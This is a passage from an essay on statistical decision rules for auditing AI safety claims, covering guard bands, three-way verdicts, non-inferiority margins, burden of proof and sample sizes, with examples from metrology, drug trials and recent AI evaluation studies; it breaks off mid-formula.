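ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, requires this agreement. According to ILAC's summary of the 2017 edition, when a customer asks for a verdict such as "pass" or "fail", the specification and decision rule must be clearly defined. The laboratory must agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. It must also document the rule and take into account the level of risk the rule carries, such as the risk of false acceptance or false rejection.

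The laboratory's report must then identify the results to which the verdict applies, the specifications that the item meets or doesn't meet, and the decision rule. It must also give the measurement uncertainty whenever this affects whether the item conforms to a limit.

Under these clauses, the chatbot's auditor would write a short statement that names the version of the chatbot and the 500 attempts, quotes the claim of fewer than 2% harmful answers, and gives the confidence interval. The statement would also explain that the chatbot passes with 4 or fewer harmful answers because a chatbot with a true rate of 2% would then have less than a 5% chance of passing. An auditor who writes only "the system passed our safety evaluation" leaves out all of this, and can do so because no comparable standard binds AI auditors.

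### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

A guard band makes a false pass less likely but a false fail more likely. The mathematics is in JCGM 106, the guide that the speeding example comes from. A joint committee of international bodies wrote it, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished it. In the guide, the probability of a false pass is called consumer's risk, because the consumer is usually the one harmed by a bad product. Producer's risk is the probability of a false fail, which leaves the producer with a good product that it cannot sell. In an AI audit, the producer is the developer, and the consumers are its customers and anyone else the system could harm.

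One of the guide's examples is a factory that makes electrical resistors, 90% of which meet their specification. The factory tests every resistor and uses a narrow guard band. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. Inspection cuts the share of bad resistors among those sold from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejected resistors are good, so a "fail" under this rule is weak evidence that a resistor is bad.

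With only two verdicts, every result that no longer counts as a pass has to count as a fail. OIML's guide states the consequence as a general rule: acting to reduce the consumer's risk always increases the producer's. The chatbot audit shows how large the effect can be with 500 attempts:

- If the auditor passes only systems with 4 or fewer harmful answers and fails all others, the risk of a false pass at a true rate of 2% drops from 46% to 2.8%, but the risk of a false fail at a true rate of 1% rises from 3% to 56%.
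- If the auditor instead fails only systems with 16 or more, false fails almost disappear. A system with a true rate of 3% now passes 57% of the time, compared with 7% under simple acceptance.

A more precise measurement lowers both risks. In another of the guide's calculations, cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth reduces the consumer's risk from about 0.1% to 0.04% and the producer's risk from 1.5% to 0.07%. An auditor without time for more tests can still avoid most wrong verdicts, but only by declining to give a clear verdict on some results. The guide mentions this option in passing, noting that one might decide to measure again, but its procedures cover only acceptance and rejection.

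### From instruments to samples

The guide covers single items measured on a continuous scale, such as length or concentration, but an auditor measures a proportion. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) extends the scheme to proportions in acceptance sampling, where an inspector checks a random sample from a batch of products to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch. The US Army and Navy developed such schemes during the Second World War and combined them into a common standard in 1950.

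In acceptance sampling, the quantity of interest is the true proportion of defective items in the batch or production process. The measurement is the number of defective items in the sample, and the measurement uncertainty is sampling error. An inspection plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of defective items the sample can contain for the batch to pass. An AI audit has the same structure, with harmful answers as the defective items. For the chatbot, simple acceptance is the plan n = 500, c = 9, and the 0.83U guard band lowers c to 4.

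Göb and colleagues also point out that official documents use "consumer's risk" for different probabilities. In the resistor example, the one bad resistor that got through is 1% of all the resistors made, about 1.2% of those accepted and 10% of the bad ones. OIML's guide uses the first kind of figure for the average risk of an inspection scheme. For an individual item, it uses something closer to the second, the probability that an accepted item with a particular measured value is bad. The standard ISO 3534-2 uses something closer to the third, the probability that an item with a given true value is accepted.

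Göb and his co-authors say the ISO 3534-2 figure is useless for judging a finished inspection, because nobody knows the true value. But they recommend it for designing an inspection, since producers and consumers usually know which defect rates they consider very good or unacceptable. The other figures require a prior distribution, which a factory can estimate from its inspection records. An auditor testing a new AI system may have no comparable records, so the probability of each verdict at a given true rate is the better basis for choosing an audit's decision rule.

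### A three-way rule for AI audits

An auditor can build a rule with three verdicts from two one-sided tests, each with a 5% limit on the risk of error. To decide whether the chatbot passes, the auditor supposes that its true rate is exactly 2% and calculates how likely such a low number of harmful answers would be. If the probability is 5% or less, the chatbot passes:

P(4 or fewer harmful answers) = 2.8%
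P(5 or fewer harmful answers) = 6.5%

The chatbot can therefore have at most 4. To decide whether it fails, the auditor does the same calculation for high numbers:

P(16 or more harmful answers) = 4.7%
P(15 or more harmful answers) = 8.1%

The chatbot fails with 16 or more harmful answers. A count from 5 to 15 is inconclusive, including the 5 in the example. The boundaries are the same as in the four-way rule with a guard band of 0.83U, but the two conditional verdicts are merged into one. The exact interval gives the same verdicts if the chatbot passes when the one-sided 95% upper limit is below 2% and fails when the one-sided lower limit is above 2%.

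The table gives the chance of each verdict at five true rates, next to the results of simple acceptance. The developer's claim is true in the first two rows and false in the last three.

| True rate | Pass (0–4) | Inconclusive (5–15) | Fail (16 or more) | Simple acceptance: pass (0–9) | Simple acceptance: fail (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89% | 11% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
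| 1% | 44% | 56% | under 0.01% | 97% | 3% |
| 2% | 3% | 92% | 5% | 46% | 54% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 57% | 43% | 7% | 93% |
| 4% | under 0.01% | 15% | 85% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The three-way rule rarely gives a wrong verdict, but it is often inconclusive. In the worst case, when a system's true rate is right at the threshold, the system falsely passes about 3% of the time, compared with 46% under simple acceptance. However, a system with a true rate of 1%, half the developer's claimed limit, passes fewer than half of its audits. A system with twice the permitted rate avoids failing about 15% of the time, nearly always because the result is inconclusive.

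Simple acceptance looks better in the rows far from the threshold. It gives the correct verdict 97% of the time at a true rate of 1%, and almost always at 4%. If developers submitted only systems that were clearly good or clearly bad, simple acceptance would serve an auditor well, and the three-way rule would turn many correct verdicts into inconclusive ones. OIML's guide makes a similar point about factories, where wrong decisions are rare if few items are near the limit. But under simple acceptance, the auditor can't tell from a count of 8 or 9 whether the system is good. The three-way rule separates the results that support a verdict from those that don't.

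The 5% risk on each side is a convention. Whether the two risks should be equal depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of error are and who bears them.

The boundaries also assume that the attempts are independent and graded correctly. If the 500 attempts were correlated and worth only 135 independent ones, a system with a true rate of 2% would show no harmful answers about 6.5% of the time, so even a count of zero would not justify a pass. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected all known significant systematic errors. An AI auditor would therefore need to correct the count for the grader's false alarms and misses before comparing it with 4 or 16, and include the uncertainty of that correction.

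### AI protocols with an inconclusive verdict

Some recent work on AI has adopted an explicit third verdict, though not yet for safety claims. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a procedure for auditing AI agents that do research. Suppose an agent runs a series of experiments and reaches a good result. Its developer may present this as a discovery, but a fresh copy of the agent might have reached the same result without the experiments. The Discovery Certification Protocol checks this by giving fresh copies the same starting information, without the original agent's measurements. If any copy matches the original score, the claim is refuted. To pass, the claim needs zero matches in enough attempts to show that the chance of a match per attempt is below 5%. With 96 attempts and no matches, the exact upper limit at 99% confidence is

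1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%

The protocol has four verdicts: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. "Not evaluated" applies to optional parts of the audit that the auditors left out or could not begin because an earlier requirement was not met. An inconclusive verdict must include one of two reasons, "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty".

Two of the paper's cases show the difference. Both involve an optional part of the audit that compares agents given real measurements with agents given neutral messages. The claim that feedback helps passes this part only if the whole 99% interval for the difference in success rates is at or above 30 percentage points, and the claim must also pass a control comparison. On radar data, 16 of 30 agents with real measurements succeeded and none of the 30 others did, but the interval ran from 9 to 78 points. The control comparison was also too imprecise,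 so the verdict was inconclusive because of statistical uncertainty. On yacht-hull data, the interval was also too wide, but the recorded reason was an incomplete audit, because a piece of data that should have stayed fixed during the control comparison had changed. More attempts could settle the radar case, but in the yacht-hull case the auditors would first have to repair the control comparison.

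Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, so the cases illustrate the vocabulary but not independent auditing. The vocabulary would suit safety audits well. Without a "not evaluated" verdict, an auditor might list a claim they had no access to test as inconclusive, or leave it out of the report.

A second proposal, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026), covers agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. It describes a statistical test that each update must pass before the agent keeps it. The test accepts an update only if the lower confidence limit of its improvement exceeds a minimum fixed in advance and the update does not damage other listed abilities by more than a set margin. The test rejects an update if it breaks a hard constraint or if the evidence shows that it misses a requirement.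 If the evidence shows neither success nor failure, the result is inconclusive.

The agent keeps its old version after either a rejection or an inconclusive result, but Lonkar recommends recording them separately because the difference matters for developing later updates and for judging what audits cost. In his simulations, the procedure accepted only 53% to 76% of beneficial updates with 5,000 observations in each of the test's samples, and all of them with 20,000. If the records listed the beneficial updates missed with the smaller samples as "rejected", a developer who read them later would mistake many good ideas for bad ones. The evidence for the proposal is thin, because Lonkar tested it only on simulated data with large differences between good and bad updates. The algorithm printed in the paper also returns a plain "reject" whenever an update misses any condition.

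### Does a third verdict let auditors avoid deciding?

Auditors could use a third verdict, "inconclusive", to avoid angering the developer with a fail or issuing a pass that may embarrass them later. The table gives this worry some support, since most systems with true rates between 1% and 3% get no clear verdict under the three-way rule.

If the rule is fixed before testing, the auditor doesn't choose the verdict. For example, 16 harmful answers are a fail and 15 are inconclusive. But an inconclusive verdict without numerical boundaries would let the auditor avoid a decision. A two-way rule doesn't make auditors more decisive in any useful sense. For a system at the threshold, the honest verdict is "we can't tell", but simple acceptance allows only a pass or a fail, so the result is close to a coin toss.

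An inconclusive verdict can also lead to a definite decision. In Lonkar's scheme, for example, the agent keeps its old version when the evidence is unclear. A developer and an auditor can likewise agree in advance on what happens to the system after an inconclusive audit, so the verdict only has to describe the evidence.

The objection does apply to the design of the audit. An auditor who wanted to avoid passing anything could make 100 attempts, too few for even a perfect chatbot to pass under the 5% rule. A developer could get the same result by cutting the audit short. Ning and colleagues require a reason for every inconclusive verdict, which makes these tactics easier to spot but does not prevent an auditor from planning too small a test. To prevent that, someone has to check the planned number of attempts before the audit starts.

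### Is a "conditional pass" just a pass?

ILAC's four-way rule has an advantage over a single inconclusive verdict because its labels show which side of the limit the result is on. Five harmful answers in 500 are much more encouraging than 15, so a label that distinguishes them seems more informative.

Many readers may notice only the word "pass" in "conditional pass". A system with a true rate of exactly 2% would get a full pass about 3% of the time and a conditional pass about 43% of the time. If readers treat both as a pass, the risk of a false pass is 46%, the same as under simple acceptance, and the guard band provides no protection. The word "conditional" may make matters worse, since it suggests that the developer will pass after meeting some condition, when in fact there is no condition and the audit has produced too little evidence.

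ILAC's model wording for reports makes it easy to mistake a conditional pass for a pass. Both texts begin with the same sentence, which states that the measured values "were observed in tolerance at the points tested". The conditional version then adds that part of the uncertainty interval lies beyond the limit and that the risk of false acceptance can reach 50%. Although the full text is accurate, a developer who wanted good publicity could quote only the first sentence.

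Misreading may matter less in a laboratory, where the customer has agreed to the decision rule and probably knows what the label means. The readers of an AI audit include journalists, legislators and the developer's customers, who have not agreed to any rule. ILAC offers no evidence on how people understand its labels, so the danger of misreading is a judgement. Still, a safety auditor has little to gain from the conditional labels. The auditor can call every result from 5 to 15 harmful answers inconclusive and print the number beside the verdict, which shows the direction of the evidence more precisely than "conditional pass" or "conditional fail" would.

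## Who should bear the doubt?

Under the three-way rule, 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts are inconclusive, but the developer still has to release the chatbot or hold it back. That decision often depends on the audit's starting assumption. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Weak evidence is rarely enough to reject the null hypothesis, so it helps whichever side that hypothesis favours.

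### "Not shown to be unsafe" and "shown to be safe"

Suppose the auditor's null hypothesis is that the chatbot meets its claim, and the auditor needs strong evidence to fail it. A chatbot whose true rate of harmful answers is 2% would give 5 or more in 97% of audits, so 5 harmful answers are no evidence against the claim. The chatbot passes because the auditor has not shown it to be unsafe.

Now suppose the null hypothesis is that the true rate is 2% or more. This is the three-way rule's test for a pass, which allows at most 4 harmful answers. The chatbot does not pass, because the auditor has not shown it to be safe. The data and the tolerated 5% risk of error are the same in both cases.

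The table shows how often a good chatbot (true rate 1%) and a bad one (4%) would pass under each rule.

| Attempts | True rate | Passes unless shown to be unsafe | Passes only if shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 4% | 86% | 0% |
| 500 | 1% | over 99.9% | 44% |
| 500 | 4% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

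If the auditor has to prove danger, a short test favors the developer of a bad chatbot, which passes 86% of the time with 50 attempts but only 15% of the time with 500. If the developer has to prove safety, a short test is useless even for a good chatbot. With 5,000 attempts, the two rules agree about both chatbots. The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters most when testing is limited, and it also affects how much testing a developer will want to allow.

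### The burden of proof in drug trials

Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. A company often can't compare a new drug with a placebo because withholding an existing effective treatment would be unethical, so it compares the new drug with that treatment instead. If the null hypothesis were that the two drugs work equally well, a small trial would rarely reject it, and the company could present a useless drug as "no different" from a good one.

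A non-inferiority test puts the burden on the company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). If C is the effect of the existing drug and T the effect of the new one, the hypotheses are

Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M
Alternative: C − T < M

M is the non-inferiority margin, the loss of effect the trial must rule out. The company succeeds if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M. A small trial usually fails because its interval is wide.

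The auditor's test for a pass works the same way, except that it compares the chatbot with a fixed 2% limit instead of an existing drug. Comparing two versions of the chatbot takes more data. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point, and the old and new versions each give 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts. The observed difference is zero, but the upper end of its 95% interval is 1.2 points by the normal approximation, or 1.4 points if the auditor combines the two Wilson intervals. Both exceed the margin, so the auditor can't call the new version non-inferior.

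An equivalence test has a margin on both sides, because its purpose is to show that two things differ by less than Δ in either direction. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which have separate null hypotheses for the difference d:

Null hypothesis 1: d ≤ −Δ
Null hypothesis 2: d ≥ +Δ

The tester has to reject both hypotheses. With a 5% risk of error in each test, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks for a stricter 95% interval in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

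Careless work makes both kinds of test easier to pass. The FDA warns that missed doses, poor measurements and patients who drop out can all make two drugs look more alike than they are. In an AI audit, prompts too weak to get harmful answers out of either version would do the same, because both versions would have rates near zero. A drug trial can guard against this with a third group on placebo, which shows whether the trial could detect a difference. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a similar check for AI, in which the auditor tries the same attacks on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability.

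### How to justify a margin

Almost anything can count as non-inferior if the margin is generous enough, so regulators want a reason for the margin chosen. The FDA uses two limits. M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug, because a new drug that loses all of that effect is no better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept.

The agency's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. The FDA used the more cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It then decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

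An AI auditor should be careful about copying the "half the benefit" step. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of requests without a safety filter and to 1% with one. The filter lowers the rate by 9 percentage points, so a replacement that kept half of that benefit would let the rate rise to 5.5%. The EMA warns against assuming that losing a large part of a treatment's effect is acceptable just because the effect is large.

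The EMA's draft guidance covers drug safety, which the FDA's guidance does not. For safety comparisons, the draft calls for a margin based on clinical judgement, such as an acceptable increase in risk. A chatbot's margin would likewise be based on how much additional harm is acceptable. If the chatbot receives a million relevant requests each month, a margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 10,000 additional harmful answers a month, and someone has to justify that number.

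EMA also says that if a trial of feasible size can't exclude a relevant difference, the company should admit this rather than pick a margin that the trial can meet. Similarly, the chatbot with 5 harmful answers would pass easily if the auditor raised the limit to 2.5%, which is one reason to record the limit before testing.

### Equivalence within 2 percentage points

Equivalence tests are rare in AI safety, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a large experiment that used them. A scaffold is software that extends a language model, for example by splitting up tasks or giving the model tools. Developers usually test models without a scaffold, and Gringras wanted to know whether the resulting safety scores still hold when one is added.

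Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, using direct questions and three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The ReAct scaffold lets a model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the results. Before collecting the data, he registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, which he considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy.

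Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points, with 90% intervals of −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28 respectively. Both effects were statistically significant, but they were small enough to fall within the margin for treating the scaffolds as equivalent to direct questions. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, far outside that margin.

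The results for individual benchmarks were less reassuring. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the 90% interval in brackets and the four equivalent results in bold.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | **−0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31)** | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | **+0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70)** | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) |
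| Truthfulness | **+0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29)** | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| Refusing the right requests | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | **−0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28)** | +6.68 (+5.04 to +8.35) |

The multi-agent scaffold is equivalent on average partly because a large loss on the bias benchmark offsets gains elsewhere. A company that relied on the average would miss that loss. Even the average for one benchmark can hide opposite effects on different models. Map-reduce barely changed the average score for resisting pressure to agree, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

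Two of the twelve results are inconclusive about equivalence because their intervals extend from inside the margin to just beyond +2. This might not matter to a safety auditor, since a change above +2 is an improvement. If the auditor asks only whether a scaffold makes safety worse by 2 points or more, eight of the twelve results are non-inferior, the other four are clearly worse, and none is inconclusive. This one-sided question is relevant for most safety claims, rather than the question of equivalence.

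The margin is the author's judgement and is not based on an estimate of harm. Gringras points out that 2 points mean something different at a safety rate of 98% than at 70%. For a chatbot that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a 2-point margin would allow that rate to triple, to 3%.

### Enough power to find a danger

A test whose null hypothesis is "no danger" can still protect the public if it has enough power, which here means a high probability of detecting a danger of a given size. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose such a requirement for studies of harmful uplift, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to cause harm. They define uplift as a ratio:

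U = performance with AI / performance without AI

Some researchers argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want a study to have at least 95% power, at a 5% significance level, to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as U ≥ 5. If the study finds no significant effect, they want an equivalence test before anyone claims the model is safe.

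This would greatly improve on the small studies they criticise, but the numbers don't fully match the argument. With 95% power and a 5% significance level, a study has a 5% risk of missing a fivefold uplift and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If missing a danger is much worse, the study should accept more false alarms to reduce misses. The U ≥ 5 example also needs justification, because a study designed to detect a fivefold uplift could easily miss a twofold one.

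### Nine successes among 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to reach such power. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

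Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. If a regulator had agreed to clear the models unless the trial found a significant uplift, the models would have passed, even though the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds almost two times in three.

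The trial's better-known estimate comes from a different analysis, a Bayesian model that pools data from all five tasks. For a typical single task, the model estimates an uplift of 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after seeing the low success rates, and it assumes the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the uplift on another.

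The trial supports some claims much better than others:

- **"AI made no difference."** The trial doesn't show this, because both intervals include an uplift of more than twofold.
- **"AI made the novices more successful."** This is likely for a typical task, according to the Bayesian model, but not established. For the three core tasks together, the observed difference goes the other way.
- **"AI did not make the novices five times as successful."** The trial supports this, since both intervals end at 2.62. However, the researchers had not set fivefold uplift as a margin in advance.
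- **"Today's AI can't help someone make a virus."** The trial says almost nothing about this. It measured the average effect of mid-2025 models on novices, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

The study concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is true only if a 2.6-fold increase is not substantial. Applied to the core tasks, it would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. A confidence interval can't determine whether that is tolerable, because that depends on the dangers of biological weapons.

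### What each error costs

Instead of using a conventional error rate such as 5%, an auditor could derive the decision from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail. On average, passing the chatbot costs the probability that it is unsafe times the cost of a false pass. Failing it costs the probability that it is safe times the cost of a false fail. Passing is cheaper if

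P(unsafe) / P(safe) < 1/L

The left side is the posterior odds that the chatbot is unsafe, given the test results. Kaur derives the same rule for deciding whether to deploy a model, where a false fail is an unnecessary delay.

With the uniform prior, the chatbot with 5 harmful answers has a 93.6% chance of being safe, or odds of about 14.5 to 1, so it should pass if L is below 14.5. With the Jeffreys prior, the break-even L is 21.8. Under either prior, a regulator who considers a false pass 10 times as bad as a false fail should pass the chatbot, and one who considers it 100 times as bad should not.

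The same calculation shows which view of the costs would justify a given cutoff. This table uses the uniform prior.

| Harmful answers in 500 attempts | Passes if L is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25,000 |
| 3 | 102 |
| 4 | 35 |
| 5 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.05 |

Simple acceptance, which passes a system with up to 9 harmful answers, makes sense if both errors are about equally bad. Passing only systems with 4 or fewer makes sense if a false pass is between 14.5 and 35 times as bad as a false fail. An auditor who passes systems with up to 15, because nobody has shown them to be unsafe, acts as if a false fail were at least 20 times as bad as a false pass. Few people would defend that ratio for a dangerous system if it were explicit.

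The break-even value depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the auditor considers only two possible true rates, 2% (unsafe) and 1% (safe). The ratio of the probabilities of getting 5 harmful answers is

(0.02/0.01)^5 × (0.98/0.99)^495 = 0.21

If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the posterior odds that the chatbot is unsafe are 0.21, and it passes only if L is below 4.8. If nine out of ten comparable systems had turned out to be safe, the prior odds would be 1 to 9 and the threshold for L would rise to 43. A developer and its critics could therefore agree about the costs but disagree about the verdict because they assume different prior odds.

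The rule also treats all unsafe systems as equally bad. With the uniform prior, the chance that the chatbot's true rate is above 3% is about 0.25%, so if it exceeds the limit, it probably does so narrowly. If harm grows steadily with the rate, a system just over the limit may do little more harm than one just under it. A more careful calculation would weigh every possible rate by the harm it causes, but the parties would then have to agree on how harmful each rate is, rather than on a single ratio.

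### The case for holding back a release

One argument for counting doubt against release is that the developer largely controls how much evidence there is. It decides how much time and access the auditor gets, and often how many attempts. If an inconclusive result blocks the release, the developer has a reason to allow a better test. Releasing an unsafe system may also do much more harm than delaying a safe one, because a delay usually ends, while a serious attack or accident can't be undone and may hurt people who never chose to use the system.

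Delay can also do harm. In the 500-attempt audit, 56% of chatbots with a true rate of 1% would be held back although they meet the claim. If the new version is safer than the one already in use, holding it back leaves the public with the less safe one. For very rare harms, statistical proof may be impossible. Kaur calculates that for any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 attempts without a failure can't halve the odds that the true rate is that rate rather than half of it. A strict burden of proof would then amount to a ban, unless the developer could offer other evidence.

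### The case for requiring proof of danger

The case for requiring the auditor to prove a violation is strongest when a fail is an accusation. A public statement that a developer's safety claim is false can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, so the auditor should have strong evidence before making one. The case is also stronger when there are many claims. Short tests would be unlikely to confirm all of 20 separate claims about a chatbot, even if it comfortably met each one, and a critic who ran enough tests would eventually find a "violation" by chance.

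This argument protects a developer from a false accusation, but it doesn't entitle the developer to a pass. An auditor can decline to call the claim either false or verified. If the system is to go ahead unless someone proves danger, the test needs high power, and Vaccaro and colleagues demand 95%. The 500-attempt audit would fail a chatbot with twice the permitted rate only 85% of the time, and a 50-attempt audit only 14% of the time. A developer who makes a claim and can pay for more testing is usually better placed to resolve the doubt than the people exposed to the system.

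### The case for leaving the decision to others

An auditor is an expert on evidence and has no special authority over how much risk society should accept. The harm from a wrong verdict also differs between users. A hospital might consider a false pass 100 times as bad as a false fail and reject the chatbot with 5 harmful answers, while a games company with an L of 5 could reasonably accept it. An auditor who issued a single verdict would impose one ratio on both. Drug regulation separates assessing the evidence from making the decision. The EMA states that a successful non-inferiority test does not automatically lead to a favourable decision, which also depends on the drug's other benefits and risks and on the quality of the trial.

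The auditor's report involves value judgements, because someone has to choose the threshold, the margin and the tolerated error rates. Someone outside the company must also have the power to delay a release. Otherwise, an inconclusive report leaves the developer free to go ahead, and the public bears the doubt even though nobody decided that it should.

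## How many tests does a verdict need?

A longer test would have reduced the doubt left by an inconclusive audit, whichever party that doubt counts against. With 500 attempts, a chatbot with a true rate of 1% passes under the three-way rule only 44% of the time. This probability is the test's power, and an auditor can calculate before testing how many attempts would raise it to 80%, a common target.

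### The distance to the threshold

Let p₀ be the threshold and p₁ the true rate of a system that ought to pass. SE₀ and SE₁ are the standard errors at those two rates. To keep the risk of a false pass at 5%, the auditor passes a system only if its observed rate is below

p₀ − 1.645 × SE₀

A system with a true rate of p₁ has an observed rate below p₁ + 0.842 × SE₁ in 80% of audits. The power is therefore 80% when these two values are equal. Each standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for n gives

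n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

This is the one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the agency's statistics handbook. For the chatbot, with p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 1%, it gives

n = [ (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.0995) / 0.01 ]² ≈ 990

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, so the handbook also gives a correction that adds 1/(p₀ − p₁) tests. The table shows the number of tests with and without this correction for a 2% threshold. For true rates above 2%, these are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of a fail.

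| True rate | Correct verdict | Attempts for 80% power | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Pass | 370 | 440 |
| 1% | Pass | 990 | 1,090 |
| 1.5% | Pass | 4,400 | 4,600 |
| 1.8% | Pass | 29,300 | 29,800 |
| 2.5% | Fail | 5,200 | 5,400 |
| 3% | Fail | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| 4% | Fail | 390 | 440 |

The number of tests needed rises steeply near the threshold because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. If the distance to the threshold halves, the standard error must also halve, which takes four times as many tests. Going from 1% to 1.5% takes about 4.5 times as many because results vary slightly more at the higher rate. In NIST's example, a factory manager wants a 90% chance of noticing that the share of defective items has risen from 10% to 20%. Because the distance is ten percentage points, 102 items are enough, or 112 with the correction.

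An auditor therefore has to decide which systems should have a good chance of passing. With 1,000 attempts, the exact binomial calculation allows up to 12 harmful answers. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% would then pass 79% of the time, but one with a true rate of 1.5% would pass only 27%. A developer who expects a rate of 1.5% would probably be paying for an inconclusive test. No number of tests makes a clear verdict likely for a system exactly at the threshold.

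These figures are for independent attempts. If the auditor runs each scenario ten times and the results have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the audit needs about 3,660 attempts instead of 990, spread over 366 scenarios.

### When no test fails

The shortest test that can support a pass is one without any failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To exclude that rate with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be 5% or less:

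n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean tests, and excluding the chatbot's 2% takes 149. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n clean tests, the upper limit for the true rate is about 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. For 500 clean tests, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.6%.

An auditor who plans for zero failures saves tests only on systems that are far better than their claims. Halving the claimed rate only doubles the number of tests under this plan, but a chatbot with a true rate of 1% would get through 149 attempts without a harmful answer only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.15%.

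A drug-safety study, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, ran into this limit during planning. The researchers considered 1,250 patients feasible. If none of them had liver problems after taking the painkiller, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases among that many patients, so they added comparison groups.

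The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the testers look for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first checking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, then applying the rule of three to samples above 30. If a grader catches only half of a chatbot's harmful answers, 299 answers without a flag rule out a true rate of 2% or higher, but not a rate of 1%.

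### How far a clean result shifts the odds

A clean result is evidence of safety only if a safe system would have been more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio. The unsafe system has a harm rate of p, and the acceptable one has a rate of r × p, where r is usually one half. After n clean tests, the ratio is

Λ₀ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]^n

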